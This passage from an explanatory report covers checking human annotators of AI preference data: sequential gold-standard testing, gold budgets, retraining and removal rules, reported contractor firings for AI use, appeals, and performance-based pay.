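To apply it here, the developer tracks how many times as likely the annotator's record is under full effort as under four-fifths effort. On clear-cut comparisons, each match multiplies this ratio by 0.95/0.86, or about 1.10, and each miss by 0.05/0.14, or about 0.36. The developer passes the annotator when the ratio reaches 19 and flags them when it falls to 1/19. These limits keep each kind of error at about 5%.

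The same rule works as a points system. A match earns one point and a miss costs 10.3. The annotator passes at 29.6 points and fails at minus 29.6. Three annotators might then fare as follows:

- One matches every gold answer and passes after 30 items.
- One misses only the twelfth item and passes after 41.
- One misses items 5, 9, 16, 21 and 26. The last of these misses brings the total to about minus 31, and the developer flags the annotator after 26 items.

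On average, a fully careful annotator gets a verdict after about 65 items, and one working at four-fifths effort gets a verdict after about 50. At 20 items a week, that takes two and a half to just over three weeks instead of more than five. Annotators whose effort lies between these two levels take longest, often more than 90 items, because their answers keep moving the total back towards the middle.

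Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, tested sequential inspection on finished datasets with known error rates. They set a strict standard that aimed to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. In one dataset, which labels names in news text, 6.4% of sentences had errors. A fixed sample needed 585 sentences to decide, while the sequential method needed 92 on average. The other dataset, of film reviews, had 2.0% errors, midway between the two levels, and the sequential method saved less there: it needed 462 items instead of 682. If the evidence is still unclear when the sequential method reaches the size of the fixed sample, Klie and colleagues recommend stopping and using the fixed sample's pass mark. In the example here, that means stopping at 107 items and requiring 98 matches.

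They were judging batches of labels, but the same arithmetic applies to people. They also show why a company should not just estimate each annotator's error rate and compare it with a target. If the true error rate is 5% and 100 labels are inspected from a batch of 1,000, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. With 200 labels, it is still nearly three.

### More gold for doubtful annotators

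A developer can vary how often gold appears, as Scale AI did, and give more of it to annotators whose records look worrying. In the company of 10,000, suppose everyone starts with 20 gold comparisons a week, and anyone who misses three or more in a week moves to 200 the next week. A fully careful annotator would miss three or more in 7.5% of weeks, and a four-fifths annotator in 55%. After the first week, the rule would move about 720 careful people and 270 careless ones to 200 comparisons a week. At that rate, they would complete a 107-item test in about half a week.

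The second week would need about 380,000 gold answers in total, or 3.8% of all comparisons. Making 20% of everybody's comparisons gold would require two million. The 230 careless annotators missed in the first week would face the same check again, with a 55% chance of being caught each time.

Bragg and colleagues had a program learn whether to follow each answer by giving the annotator a gold question, giving them real work, or replacing them. In simulations, it tested new annotators first, then made about one question in six a gold question, and added more after a wrong answer. The researchers also replayed real people's answers to questions with known answers, which asked them to match a name in a sentence to the right Wikipedia page. They compared the program with a policy that tested everyone seven times at the start and dropped anyone who made more than one mistake.

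| Answers replayed | Accuracy without testing | Accuracy with seven tests at the start | Accuracy with adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 79.8% | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Rajpal | 84.9% | 86.8% | 87.7% |
| LinTag | 76.3% | 78.4% | 79.6% |

Adaptive testing helped most on LinWiki, where some inaccurate people answered a great many questions. It helped less on the other two datasets, where inaccurate people tended to leave early. A company therefore has more reason to use adaptive testing if its annotators stay for months rather than an afternoon. The comparison does not account for lapses in attention, because the researchers did not know the original order of the answers and replayed them in random order. Bragg and colleagues add that gold questions suit only work with objective answers, which for preferences means clear-cut comparisons.

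### Pooling results over time and across tasks

An annotator who does several short jobs may see only a few gold items in each, but combining the results gives a larger sample without extra testing. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) describes a system that did this for people checking whether image descriptions were correct. Each task contained 58 questions, including three with known answers. Judging a task on those three alone would be harsh, since someone who is right 95% of the time will miss at least one of them in 14% of tasks. The researchers instead based each person's rating on the last 30 known-answer questions, which came from about ten tasks. If the rating was too low, they still accepted a task when the person got all three of its known-answer questions right.

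Pooling slows detection. If a person with a 95% record starts guessing on everything, their expected rating after one more task is 90.5%, because 27 of the 30 checks come from before they started guessing. The exception for a perfect task also lets some bad work through, since a guesser gets all three yes-or-no checks right one time in eight. To reduce the delay, a developer can keep two scores, one over a long period to measure small differences and one over the last 20 or so items to catch a sudden collapse.

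Pooling gold comparisons across different kinds of work assumes that an annotator puts similar effort into each. With 27 gold comparisons from each of four topics, a developer can tell whether an annotator guesses on a fifth of the work overall, but can detect guessing within a single topic only if it is more frequent, such as on half of the work.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Each gold comparison replaces a real one, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many to use. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler solved a version of this problem in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013). In their version, several annotators estimate each real quantity, such as a price. Each annotator gives ℓ answers, k to control items with known answers and the rest to real items. The developer uses the control items to measure how far each annotator tends to be too high or too low, corrects the annotator's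 other estimates accordingly, and averages the corrected estimates for each item.

In the simplest case, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to:

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

More control items improve the corrections, which lowers the numerator, but they leave fewer real answers to average, which lowers the denominator. The best number of control items, k, is close to √ℓ. With 1,000 answers per annotator, that is about 31 control items, or 3%. If annotators also differ in how erratic they are, the best number is closer to √(3ℓ), or about 55.

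A more elaborate method also judges annotators by how well they agree with one another on the real items. It needs only about ℓ/√N control items, where ℓ is the number of answers each annotator gives and N is the number of real items. With 1,000 answers each and 10,000 real items, about ten control items would be enough. But the method depends on a correct model of how people make mistakes. When the researchers deliberately gave it a wrong model, almost half the budget had to go to control items, and it still did worse than the simpler method.

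The results assume numerical answers, and the researchers tested them on students' guesses at the prices of household goods and on forecasts of American football results. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviews of *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, they said they expected the square-root rule to hold also for answers chosen from a list, with a multiplier that depends on the task. One reviewer objected that the analysis assumes everyone judges the same number of items, when in practice a few people do most of the work. The researchers replied that the results should extend to uneven workloads.

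For preference comparisons, the greater difficulty is that the rule minimises the error of averages over many people, while a company that collects one judgement per comparison has nothing to average and needs to know which individuals are careless. Thirty-one items are too few to identify careless annotators who guess on only a fifth of their work. Using somewhat more control items than the rule recommends adds little error, though. With 1,000 answers per annotator, raising k from 31 to 107 increases the squared error by only 6%, whereas raising it to 200, or one item in five, increases it by 18%.

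### Expert time and repeated exposure

Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that expert inspection doesn't scale, because a company that can pay experts to inspect a few hundred labels per annotator every week could pay them to do the annotation instead. It would then have to decide who checks the experts.

A reusable gold set avoids much of this work. If a careful expert judgement takes three minutes, inspecting 107 labels from each of 10,000 annotators would take 53,500 hours, or about 250 experts working full-time for the five weeks it takes the labels to accumulate. Having three experts judge one gold set of 107 comparisons would take about 16 hours, no matter how many annotators are checked against it.

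That saving creates a security problem. If ordinary comparisons go to only one annotator each, any comparison that two annotators have seen is almost certainly gold. Suppose ten annotators tell each other which comparisons they have seen, and each sees 20 gold comparisons a week, drawn at random without repeats from the set of 107. Together they can identify 58% of the set after one week and 94% after two, long before the company has enough answers to judge any of them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) also warns that annotators can identify gold questions collectively. Bragg and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which people build programs that answer the known gold questions correctly and everything else at random.

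A larger pool makes this much harder. With 2,000 gold comparisons, the same ten people would identify less than 1% of the pool after one week and about 9% after five. Most of the work is finding that many clear-cut pairs. If only one ordinary pair in ten is suitable, one expert has to read 20,000 pairs to find them, which takes 1,000 hours. Two more experts need another 200 hours to check the selection. Even if the company replaces the pool every five weeks, these 1,200 hours are only about 2% of the time it would take to inspect everyone's work.

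For a small team, inspecting each annotator's labels takes less time than building a pool of 2,000 gold comparisons. Inspecting 107 labels from each of 40 annotators, about the number who worked on InstructGPT, takes 214 hours. The two methods take the same time at roughly 225 annotators. In practice the break-even point is lower, because many of the inspected labels would be for close comparisons and the experts would need to inspect more labels per annotator.

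With a large pool, annotators also take different tests, some harder than others. The company can limit this by sorting the pool into difficulty bands and giving every annotator the same mix.

*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* points to a cheaper source of gold, which is to have a program generate many items from each one an expert prepares. For preference comparisons, a program could copy a summary that experts have approved and change a name, date or figure in the copy. The original is then better for a definite reason. However, if all the generated faults are of this kind, annotators can learn to look for altered details and ignore everything else, so the company would still need some gold comparisons in which the worse answer is unaltered model output.

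## Retraining, suspending and removing annotators

When an annotator's gold score falls too low, the developer has to decide what to do about the annotator and what to do about the comparisons they have already judged. The usual sequence has five steps, though few projects describe all of them:

1. The developer shows the annotator some of the items they missed and explains the gold answers.
2. If the score stays low, the developer pauses the annotator so that no more doubtful labels come in.
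3. The annotator retrains on the kind of item they got wrong.
4. The annotator takes a requalification test before returning to paid work.
5. The developer removes anyone who fails this test or falls below the mark again later.

A suspension needs less evidence than removal because the developer can reverse it. It still costs the annotator income, especially if the retraining is unpaid. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, in which American data workers describe their conditions, lists unpaid training time among their problems.

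The requalification test needs new items because the annotator has just seen the answers to the old ones. Even with new items, a pass is weak evidence that the retraining worked. For example, an annotator who guesses on a tenth of the work has a 43% chance of passing the test of 107 clear-cut gold comparisons with a pass mark of 98. If 100 such annotators fail it and go through retraining, about 43 will pass a second test even if they learned nothing. A developer can measure the effect of retraining by retesting some of the paused annotators without it and comparing the pass rates.

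### Rules that projects have published

Most published rules come from projects that labelled something other than preferences. One exception is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which describes how a team at Meta collected the Community Alignment dataset, for which people picked their favourite of four model responses. Annotators for *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) did a similar task, choosing the better of two arguments.

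The other three projects did not collect comparisons. Annotators judged arguments one at a time for *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019). Annotators for *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026) labelled the sentiment of about 200,000 Bangla comments on Bangladesh's 2024 uprising. Those for *MultiProSE* (Al-Henaki, Al-Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) labelled sentiment and emotion in 8,000 passages of Arabic news.

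| Project | What annotators judged | What triggered action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | Preferences between model responses | Two failed attention checks in training | Removal |
| *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* | Better of two arguments | 30% or more of test pairs wrong, or too little agreement with other annotators | Loss of the annotator's judgements |
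| *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* | Quality of single arguments | More than 20% of test questions wrong | Removal and loss of judgements |
| Alim and colleagues | Sentiment | Agreement with gold labels below a threshold | Pause, retraining and requalification; review of affected batches |
| Al-Henaki and colleagues | Sentiment and emotion | "Trust score" below 70% | Loss of all the annotator's labels |

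Of these five, only *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* used gold comparisons. Its researchers first built test pairs from arguments whose individual quality scores were far apart. In later rounds they used pairs on which at least 90% of annotators had agreed. The second trigger in the table is separate from the gold test, so an annotator could match most of the gold answers and still have their judgements removed for disagreeing with other annotators. The researchers could be this strict because about 16 judgements per pair remained after filtering. A developer who collects only one judgement per comparison loses the whole comparison whenever a judgement is removed.

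Strict rules remove a noticeable share of annotators, even from a preselected group. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* used 600 annotators who had been reliable in earlier tasks, and its 20% limit still typically removed 5% to 10% of the contributors to each subtask.

The Community Alignment team says it mainly gave annotators more guidance when quality was poor, but it also removed more than 350 people who had failed several quality or performance checks. The dataset had 3,603 contributors, so this was roughly one in ten, whether or not that total includes the people removed.

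Its two-failure rule probably caught few careless people during training. Someone choosing at random among the four responses would fail three-quarters of the attention checks. But checks made up only 9.4% of the training tasks, so if they were placed at random and each depended on a single choice, only about 15% of people choosing at random would have failed twice in their ten tasks. Careful people were at almost no risk, since someone who slips on 2% of attention checks would have less than one chance in 5,000 of failing two.

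The same rule would be much too harsh for gold comparisons, which careful annotators sometimes miss. An annotator who matches 95% of the gold answers will miss two or more out of 20 about 26% of the time. A rule that counts failures but not successes also becomes stricter the longer someone works.

Al-Henaki and colleagues set a percentage instead, which avoids that problem. They tested 15 candidates on 100 gold texts, hired the best three, and then mixed 100 gold texts into each round of work. The same 70% mark applied to entry and to keeping an annotator's labels, whereas InstructGPT's 75% cutoffs applied only to entry. If the trust score is the share of gold labels matched, an annotator whose true match rate is 70% will fall below the mark in about 45% of rounds. At a true rate of 80%, this will happen in under 1% of rounds. A single mark therefore works only if the people hired are well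 above it, which hiring the top three candidates made more likely.

However, the annotators' later scores may be partly due to memory. They were told about their mistakes on gold texts, and the project had only about 400 of these texts. If the team drew 100 at random for each round, about 25 of them would have appeared in the previous round.

Alim and colleagues describe the fullest version of the five-step sequence. Each of their 14 annotators needed a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65 to qualify. Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, and with this dataset's mix of labels, 0.65 corresponds to matching about 78% of the answers. During the main work, 2% of the items were gold. Annotators who fell below the required threshold had to stop work, retrain on the relevant kinds of ambiguous comment, and qualify again.

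Two annotators labelled each comment, so each person gave about 28,500 labels and saw roughly 570 gold items over about eight months. That is about 16 gold items a week, too few to justify pausing an annotator on one week's results. An annotator who matches 85% of gold labels in the long run would fall below 78% in about one week in five.

### How often papers describe these checks

Few projects publish such rules. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. On a smaller set of papers, the model's answers matched those the researchers had agreed on 80% of the time, while two human readers of the same papers agreed with each other 79% of the time.

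| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Released annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotator training | 18.7% |

For about four tasks in five, a reader cannot learn whether the annotators were trained, let alone retrained after a poor score. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that a missing description does not prove there was no training. They also found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which favours papers that emphasise their annotation, so the true reporting rates may be lower.

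Researchers who annotate data to build a dataset report more about quality control than those who use people to evaluate a model's output. The difference held after the survey team allowed for publication year. Published rules therefore cover dataset projects better than the evaluations that companies and researchers use to compare models.

### Checking people by their written reasons

Gold comparisons would have been a poor fit for Community Alignment because the instructions told annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. The team instead asked annotators to explain their choices.

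During training, annotators wrote a reason for every choice. The team trained its own auditors and the vendor's managers to grade these reasons as high, medium or low quality, and they checked a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. Each group of 500 annotators could start production only when at least 85% of its reasons earned a medium or high grade. In production, annotators explained 28% of their choices. The team removed annotators who gave two or more poor reasons, copied and pasted their explanations, or seemed to have written them with AI.

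One annotator explained that they preferred a response because it gave measured advice and recognised that children develop at their own pace. An auditor can tell from this explanation that the annotator read the response, even if the auditor disagrees with the choice. Annotators with unusual tastes can therefore pass the audit, although they might fail a gold comparison based on an expert's taste.

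Grading annotators on their written reasons also grades their writing, though. Annotators in France, Italy, Brazil and India had to write their reasons in English so that the vendor could audit them. Someone who judged carefully in Hindi could get a low grade because their English was awkward. An annotator who picks a response without reading the others can still write a plausible reason for the choice. To make this harder, a developer can also ask what was wrong with the rejected responses.

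### What retraining can mend

Retraining works best when the annotator has misunderstood a rule. In one example from Alim and colleagues, a news post quotes the prime minister as saying that a former household employee now owns four billion taka. One comment reads, "Ah, what a matter of pride!" The gold label is negative because the comment is sarcastic, but an annotator who takes the words literally will mark it positive. A few explained examples may be enough to correct this, and the improvement is easy to check. If an annotator who used to get nearly every sarcastic comment wrong now gets five new ones right, the change is probably not luck.

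Missing skills are harder to teach. An annotator can learn to add up an invoice before choosing between two totals, but a short course won't make someone who can't program a good judge of code. If that person judges everyday advice well, it makes sense to take them off code and keep them on advice.

A careless annotator already knows how to do the work, so retraining may not help much. A warning might help for a while because it shows them that someone is checking. The box-drawing experiments by Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that the checking has to continue, since accuracy held steady only when gold photographs kept appearing. A developer who lets a careless annotator return should therefore give them a larger share of gold comparisons for the next few weeks.

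Working conditions sometimes cause poor gold scores. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelance communications expert working on a contract for a leading AI lab describes how the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Such a rule gives annotators a good reason to skim. If many annotators' gold scores fall in the week a time limit changes, the developer should review the limit before retraining anyone.

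Retraining annotators on a gold standard that differs from their own preferences can change what they choose without changing what they prefer. This is useful if the developer wants annotators to apply its standard, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It would be unsuitable for a dataset such as Community Alignment, which is meant to record annotators' own preferences.

### Labels the annotator has already given

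Al-Henaki and colleagues discard all of an annotator's work once their trust score falls below 70%. This rule is simple, but it can waste good work. An annotator who scores 69% is getting most labels right, while guessing among the three sentiment categories would be right about a third of the time. The final dataset has three labels for each of its 8,000 texts, so either no annotator fell below 70% or the team replaced the discarded labels.

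When a developer discards all of an annotator's judgements, how much useful data it loses depends on how careless the annotator was. Suppose someone has judged 10,000 comparisons and guessed on a fifth of them. Discarding all 10,000 judgements removes 2,000 guesses, about half of which were right by chance, but also loses 8,000 careful judgements. If the same person had guessed on everything, the developer would lose nothing of value.

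Several projects judge the work batch by batch. *CrowdWorkSheets* describes a team that dropped only the batches with failed checks. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), participants labelled posts about well-being in bundles of 30, each with three attention checks, and the researchers excluded a bundle's labels if the participant failed two of the three checks. Alim and colleagues reviewed the batches affected by a low score and relabelled them where necessary. This saves the good labels but takes more staff time.

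To identify the affected batches, a developer has to work out when the annotator's accuracy began to fall. A careful annotator given 20 gold comparisons a week gets about 19 right. If that person starts guessing on everything, the score drops to about 10, which is visible almost at once. If they start guessing on a fifth of the work, the score drops only to about 17, which a careful person will often get by chance. In that case the developer can date the decline only roughly, and should review the work from several weeks before the first bad score.

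A team can also keep doubtful labels and give them less weight. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a lower reliability multiplier for one annotator means the reward model is trained to treat that person's labels as more likely to be mistaken. Removing or discounting labels does not necessarily improve the finished model.

All of these remedies require a record of which annotator made each judgment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares Community Alignment with HH, an older public dataset of 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators. HH does not separate the comparisons by annotator, so its users cannot remove one person's work. Even with good records, deleting a label does not undo its effect on a model that has already trained on it, so the developer has to train again without it.

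### Removal on commercial platforms

In 2019, Scale AI stopped using freelancers on its work for OpenAI if they did badly on hidden benchmark items. This is still the clearest commercial case of removing annotators for poor gold scores. The best-documented recent removals were for a different reason.

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors who help OpenAI improve ChatGPT read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox spoke to three contractors, two of whom said that people had been fired or "offboarded" for this. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked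 off ASAP". According to one of the internal documents Cox obtained, a project could involve more than 10,000 people.

These accounts show that such removals happen, but not how often. They cover various projects, so some of the people removed may have been doing tasks other than comparing responses.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI models. A Mercor spokesperson told 404 Media that clients need its experts' own judgement, that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. The 404 Media report contains no detailed public reply from OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

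None of these reports links the removals to gold scores, and gold comparisons would be a poor way to catch AI use. Clear-cut pairs make good gold comparisons, but AI models also judge them best, as Liu, Cai and colleagues found when they tested reward models. An annotator who pastes every pair into a chatbot may therefore get an excellent gold score.

Gold comparisons are much better at catching sabotage. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Someone who did each half the time would match only about 28% of clear-cut gold answers, so ten gold comparisons would almost certainly expose them.

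OpenAI's contractors rely on human reviewers to find AI use. According to the instructions that Cox saw, reviewers may not use detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Warning signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and very fast work. Each can have an innocent explanation, since experienced annotators work quickly and some people use many dashes. Mercor says it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, but does not explain in its statement how it confirms a suspicion.

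Software can also track what people do on the page. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* told participants not to use AI, blocked AI agents that operate a web browser, and flagged anyone who copied the text of an item. At the screening stage, its safeguards flagged 38% of the people who began the study. Copying text is more direct evidence of AI use than punctuation, but it isn't proof, because people may copy a phrase to look it up or translate it. The researchers could leave out the flagged labels, but a platform needs stronger evidence than a flag to dismiss an annotator.

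### Explanations and appeals

A mistaken removal can deprive an annotator of most of their income. An October 2026 report by DiPLab, a French academic research group, and Reversing.Works, a technical team that investigates online work platforms, studied 35 European contributors to Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The contributors earned €1,214 a month on average, and many got between 70% and 100% of their income from the platform. Much of the work is preference comparison. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* quotes Outlier's general instructions, under which contributors decide which of two model responses is better and explain why.

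According to Ciraolo's summary in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), the report accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work, underpaying them, tracking them, and passing their data to third parties without consent. Scale AI did not respond, according to La Nación. These accusations concern pay and surveillance, so they are not evidence that Outlier removes people for low gold scores.

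Workers on several platforms complain that they can't see how companies judge them. Bianet reports that many feel absorbed into an opaque, automated system that treats their expertise as disposable. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list unclear evaluation metrics, inadequate training and loss of access to work among the problems American data workers face.

In the OpenAI projects, some of the secrecy is deliberate. The reviewers' instructions say not to tell contractors why a reviewer suspects AI use, because it is "easier for them to hide if they know what you look for". One contractor, who admitted using AI, showed 404 Media what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. An innocent person who received such a letter would not know which work to defend.

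If a developer shows a removed annotator the hidden gold comparisons they missed, the annotator can pass the answers on to others. If the developer shows them nothing, a careful person may lose their job because of a wrong gold answer that nobody discovers. On Appen's platform, annotators can contest a faulty test question only if the customer has let them see the answers.

A developer can offer an appeal without revealing its gold set. An expert who took no part in the original decision can judge the missed comparisons again, without seeing the gold answers or the annotator's choices. If the expert agrees with the annotator on several of them, the problem is probably in the gold set. The annotator can also take a second test on new items. This matters in a large workforce, where a test with a 5% error rate will wrongly flag hundreds of careful people.

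An appeal against a suspicion of AI use needs a different test, because the annotator may have scored well all along. The developer could ask them to judge a few new comparisons on a video call and explain each choice. This would give someone who had done the work themselves a fair chance to show it, and reviewers would not have to reveal what made them suspicious.

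## Tying pay to the gold score

Suspension and removal affect only the annotators who score badly. A company can also make part of every annotator's pay depend on the gold score. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the company) pays an agent (the annotator) for work whose quality the principal can't observe directly.

### What each side wants

Reading two answers carefully takes time and concentration, while clicking at random takes almost none. If both pay the same, an annotator who cares only about money and effort will click at random. The company would like to pay for the effort rate η, but it sees only the gold score, which depends partly on luck.

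Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the two sides' interests with two formulas:

Annotator's benefit = G(w) − E(η)

Company's benefit = μ(η) − w

Here w is the pay, G(w) is how much the annotator values it, E(η) is the burden of effort on the annotator, and μ(η) is what the data are worth to the company. The company announces a pay rule, and the annotator then chooses the effort rate η that suits them best. The rule must leave the annotator at least as well off as they would be if they turned down the job.

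A company that could see η would ask for the most profitable effort rate and pay just enough to get it. A company that sees only gold scores makes less profit, because annotators dislike risk. When pay depends on the score, careful annotators sometimes earn less through bad luck, so they want higher average pay to accept the job. This loss of profit is roughly proportional to the variance of pay, which is the square of its typical distance from the average.

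### A bonus for reaching a pass mark

Suppose the company pays a £50 bonus to anyone who matches at least 86% of the clear-cut gold answers. As in the earlier examples, the average match rate is 95% at full effort and 86% at four-fifths effort. Suppose also that each extra percentage point of effort costs the annotator 25p in time and tiredness. An extra point of effort is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the bonus by at least half a percentage point.

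With 100 gold comparisons, raising effort from 80% to 90% lifts the annotator's chance of earning the bonus from 57% to 95%. Going from 90% to 100% adds only five percentage points. The annotator therefore stops raising effort somewhere above the pass mark, where the bonus is almost certain.

| Gold comparisons | Effort the annotator chooses | Chance of missing the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 1.0% |
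| 1,000 | 86% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 0.1% |

More gold comparisons make the score less dependent on luck, so the annotator needs a smaller safety margin and cuts effort. With 1,000 gold comparisons, an annotator who cuts effort from 94% to 86% has about one chance in 280 of missing the bonus, compared with less than one in a billion if effort had stayed at 94%. An ordinary statistical calculation would give the lower figure because it treats effort as fixed.

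The company can respond by raising the pass mark. With 1,000 gold comparisons, a mark of about 90% brings effort back to 94%. The annotator then misses the bonus 0.3% of the time, which is only about 70% fewer undeserved failures than with 100 gold comparisons.

### Pay that rises with the score

Under linear pay, the annotator earns a fixed amount for each point of the gold score. One more point of effort raises the expected score by 0.45 points, so the company has to pay about 56p per point of score to cover the 25p cost. There is no pass mark to stay just above, and bad luck costs a little money instead of the whole bonus. For an annotator working at 94% effort, pay would typically vary as follows:

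| Gold comparisons | Typical swing in pay with the bonus | Typical swing with linear pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | £4.95 | £1.48 |
| 1,000 | £2.70 | £0.47 |

The loss scales with the square of these swings, so with ten times as many gold comparisons it falls to about 30% of its earlier level under the bonus and to 10% under linear pay.

However, linear pay gives the company less control over how much effort people choose, as Liu, Cai and colleagues point out. For example, an annotator who finds careful reading twice as tiring would need 50p to make up for each point of effort. With 1,000 gold comparisons and a pass mark of 86%, this person would still put in about 85% effort to earn the bonus. Linear pay at 56p per point of score would give them only 25p for each point of effort, so they would have no financial reason to try.

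### How quickly the loss shrinks

Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that these patterns hold generally when the number of monitored items, n, is large. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and 1/n with linear pay. They also prove that no pay rule can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the bonus result to companies that estimate effort by maximum likelihood, so this more sophisticated scoring method does not remove the problem.

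Earlier theory was much more favourable to bonuses. In *Monitoring with Rich Data*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) assumed that the agent chooses from a limited list of actions. They found that a bonus then makes the loss shrink exponentially, as fast as any pay rule can, while linear pay does much worse. The assumption explains the favourable result, because an annotator who can choose only between 80% and 100% effort can't reduce it one point at a time, and a large enough gold set will easily distinguish the two levels.

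The table shows each loss as a percentage of its value at 100 gold comparisons. The last column assumes clear-cut comparisons and only those two effort levels.

| Gold comparisons | Bonus, any effort level | Linear pay, any effort level | Bonus, two effort levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 66 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 10 | almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 1 | almost 0 |

Halving the loss from its level at 100 gold comparisons takes 200 comparisons with linear pay and about 320 with a bonus. Cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 with linear pay and about 5,400 with a bonus. But these rates don't show which rule has the smaller loss at 100 comparisons, because the two losses can start from very different levels. Frick and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results.

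The quality of the gold comparisons matters as well as their number. Under linear pay and at an effort rate of 90%, a company needs about 24 times as many items to get the same loss if it uses close comparisons, on which careful people give the gold answer 65% of the time, instead of clear-cut ones.

Even in theory, the best choice depends on how annotators choose their effort. The two-level case roughly describes someone who decides each morning whether to work properly or click through. The model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, which seems more realistic for annotation, is closer to someone who gradually reads a little faster.

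### What the theory assumes

If annotators did not mind risk, a suitable linear rule would remove the loss even with very few gold comparisons, because they would care only about average pay, and luck evens out on average. Most people who depend on annotation for their income probably would mind losing a £50 bonus. They may hardly notice a swing of a few pence, in which case the choice between the two rules matters little.

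The theory also assumes that annotators know the rule and can judge their chances. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that people can respond very differently to nearly identical rules. They asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to correct an article containing 20 planted spelling errors, for $0.50 plus a possible $1 bonus. To earn the bonus, one group had to find at least five errors. Another had to find at least 25% of the errors that other people found, so its target was at most five. The second group found 1.9 more errors on average, perhaps because they did not know how few they needed to find. Similarly, annotators who don't know their gold score or the exact pass mark can't aim to stop just above the mark. A company can exploit this uncertainty, but people may regard a vague bonus rule as unfair.

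Some people also take pride in their work, and many fear dismissal or a rejected task. In another part of the same study, Ho and colleagues promised some people their base pay as long as they found at least one error. When no bonus was on offer, these people found 1.5 fewer errors than people without that promise. Ordinary flat pay therefore gives people some reason to work carefully, because they think bad work might go unpaid.

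The most fragile assumption is that the gold score measures effort on all the work. A bonus gives annotators a stronger reason to learn to spot the gold comparisons and work carefully only on those. Careful annotators also lose money when a gold answer is wrong, and a gold set full of close comparisons rewards those who guess the experts' tastes. Liu, Wang and colleagues also assume that the company knows enough about annotators' costs to predict how they will respond to a rule. In practice, a company would have to learn this by trial and error.

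### What bonuses have done in practice

Bonuses are common in research. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 papers on how people make decisions with AI help and found that 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus. Researchers generally chose the size of the bonus by rule of thumb. The experiments below compare bonuses with flat pay, but none measures how the company's loss changes as the number of gold items grows. The Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues doesn't measure this either. It offered everyone the same bonus and tested which kind of check better distinguishes between annotators.

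Ho and colleagues found the clearest benefits from performance pay. In one proofreading experiment, people spotted 1.3 more errors than those on flat pay when they could earn an extra $1 for finding 75% of the errors that others found. Paying people the extra dollar whether or not they met the target helped just as much, but cost $1.50 per person instead of $0.97. In later experiments, pass marks of 25% and 75% worked about equally well, while a $0.05 bonus had little or no effect.

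The same researchers found that a bonus did not help when people transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Accuracy was only 75.4% without a bonus, which left plenty of room to improve, but people who spent longer were no more accurate. They had probably reached the limit of what they could make out. In the proofreading task, however, people who took longer found more errors.

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) tested a bonus on 307 annotators, who judged from photographs whether building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. Some could earn £3 on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were right. Those offered the bonus reached 80.1% accuracy, against 78.2% for the others, and spent 27% longer on each picture. A ten-label test rewards improvement only weakly. Someone who labels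 80% of pictures correctly has a 68% chance of passing, and improving to 90% raises that to 93%, which adds only about 76p to expected pay.

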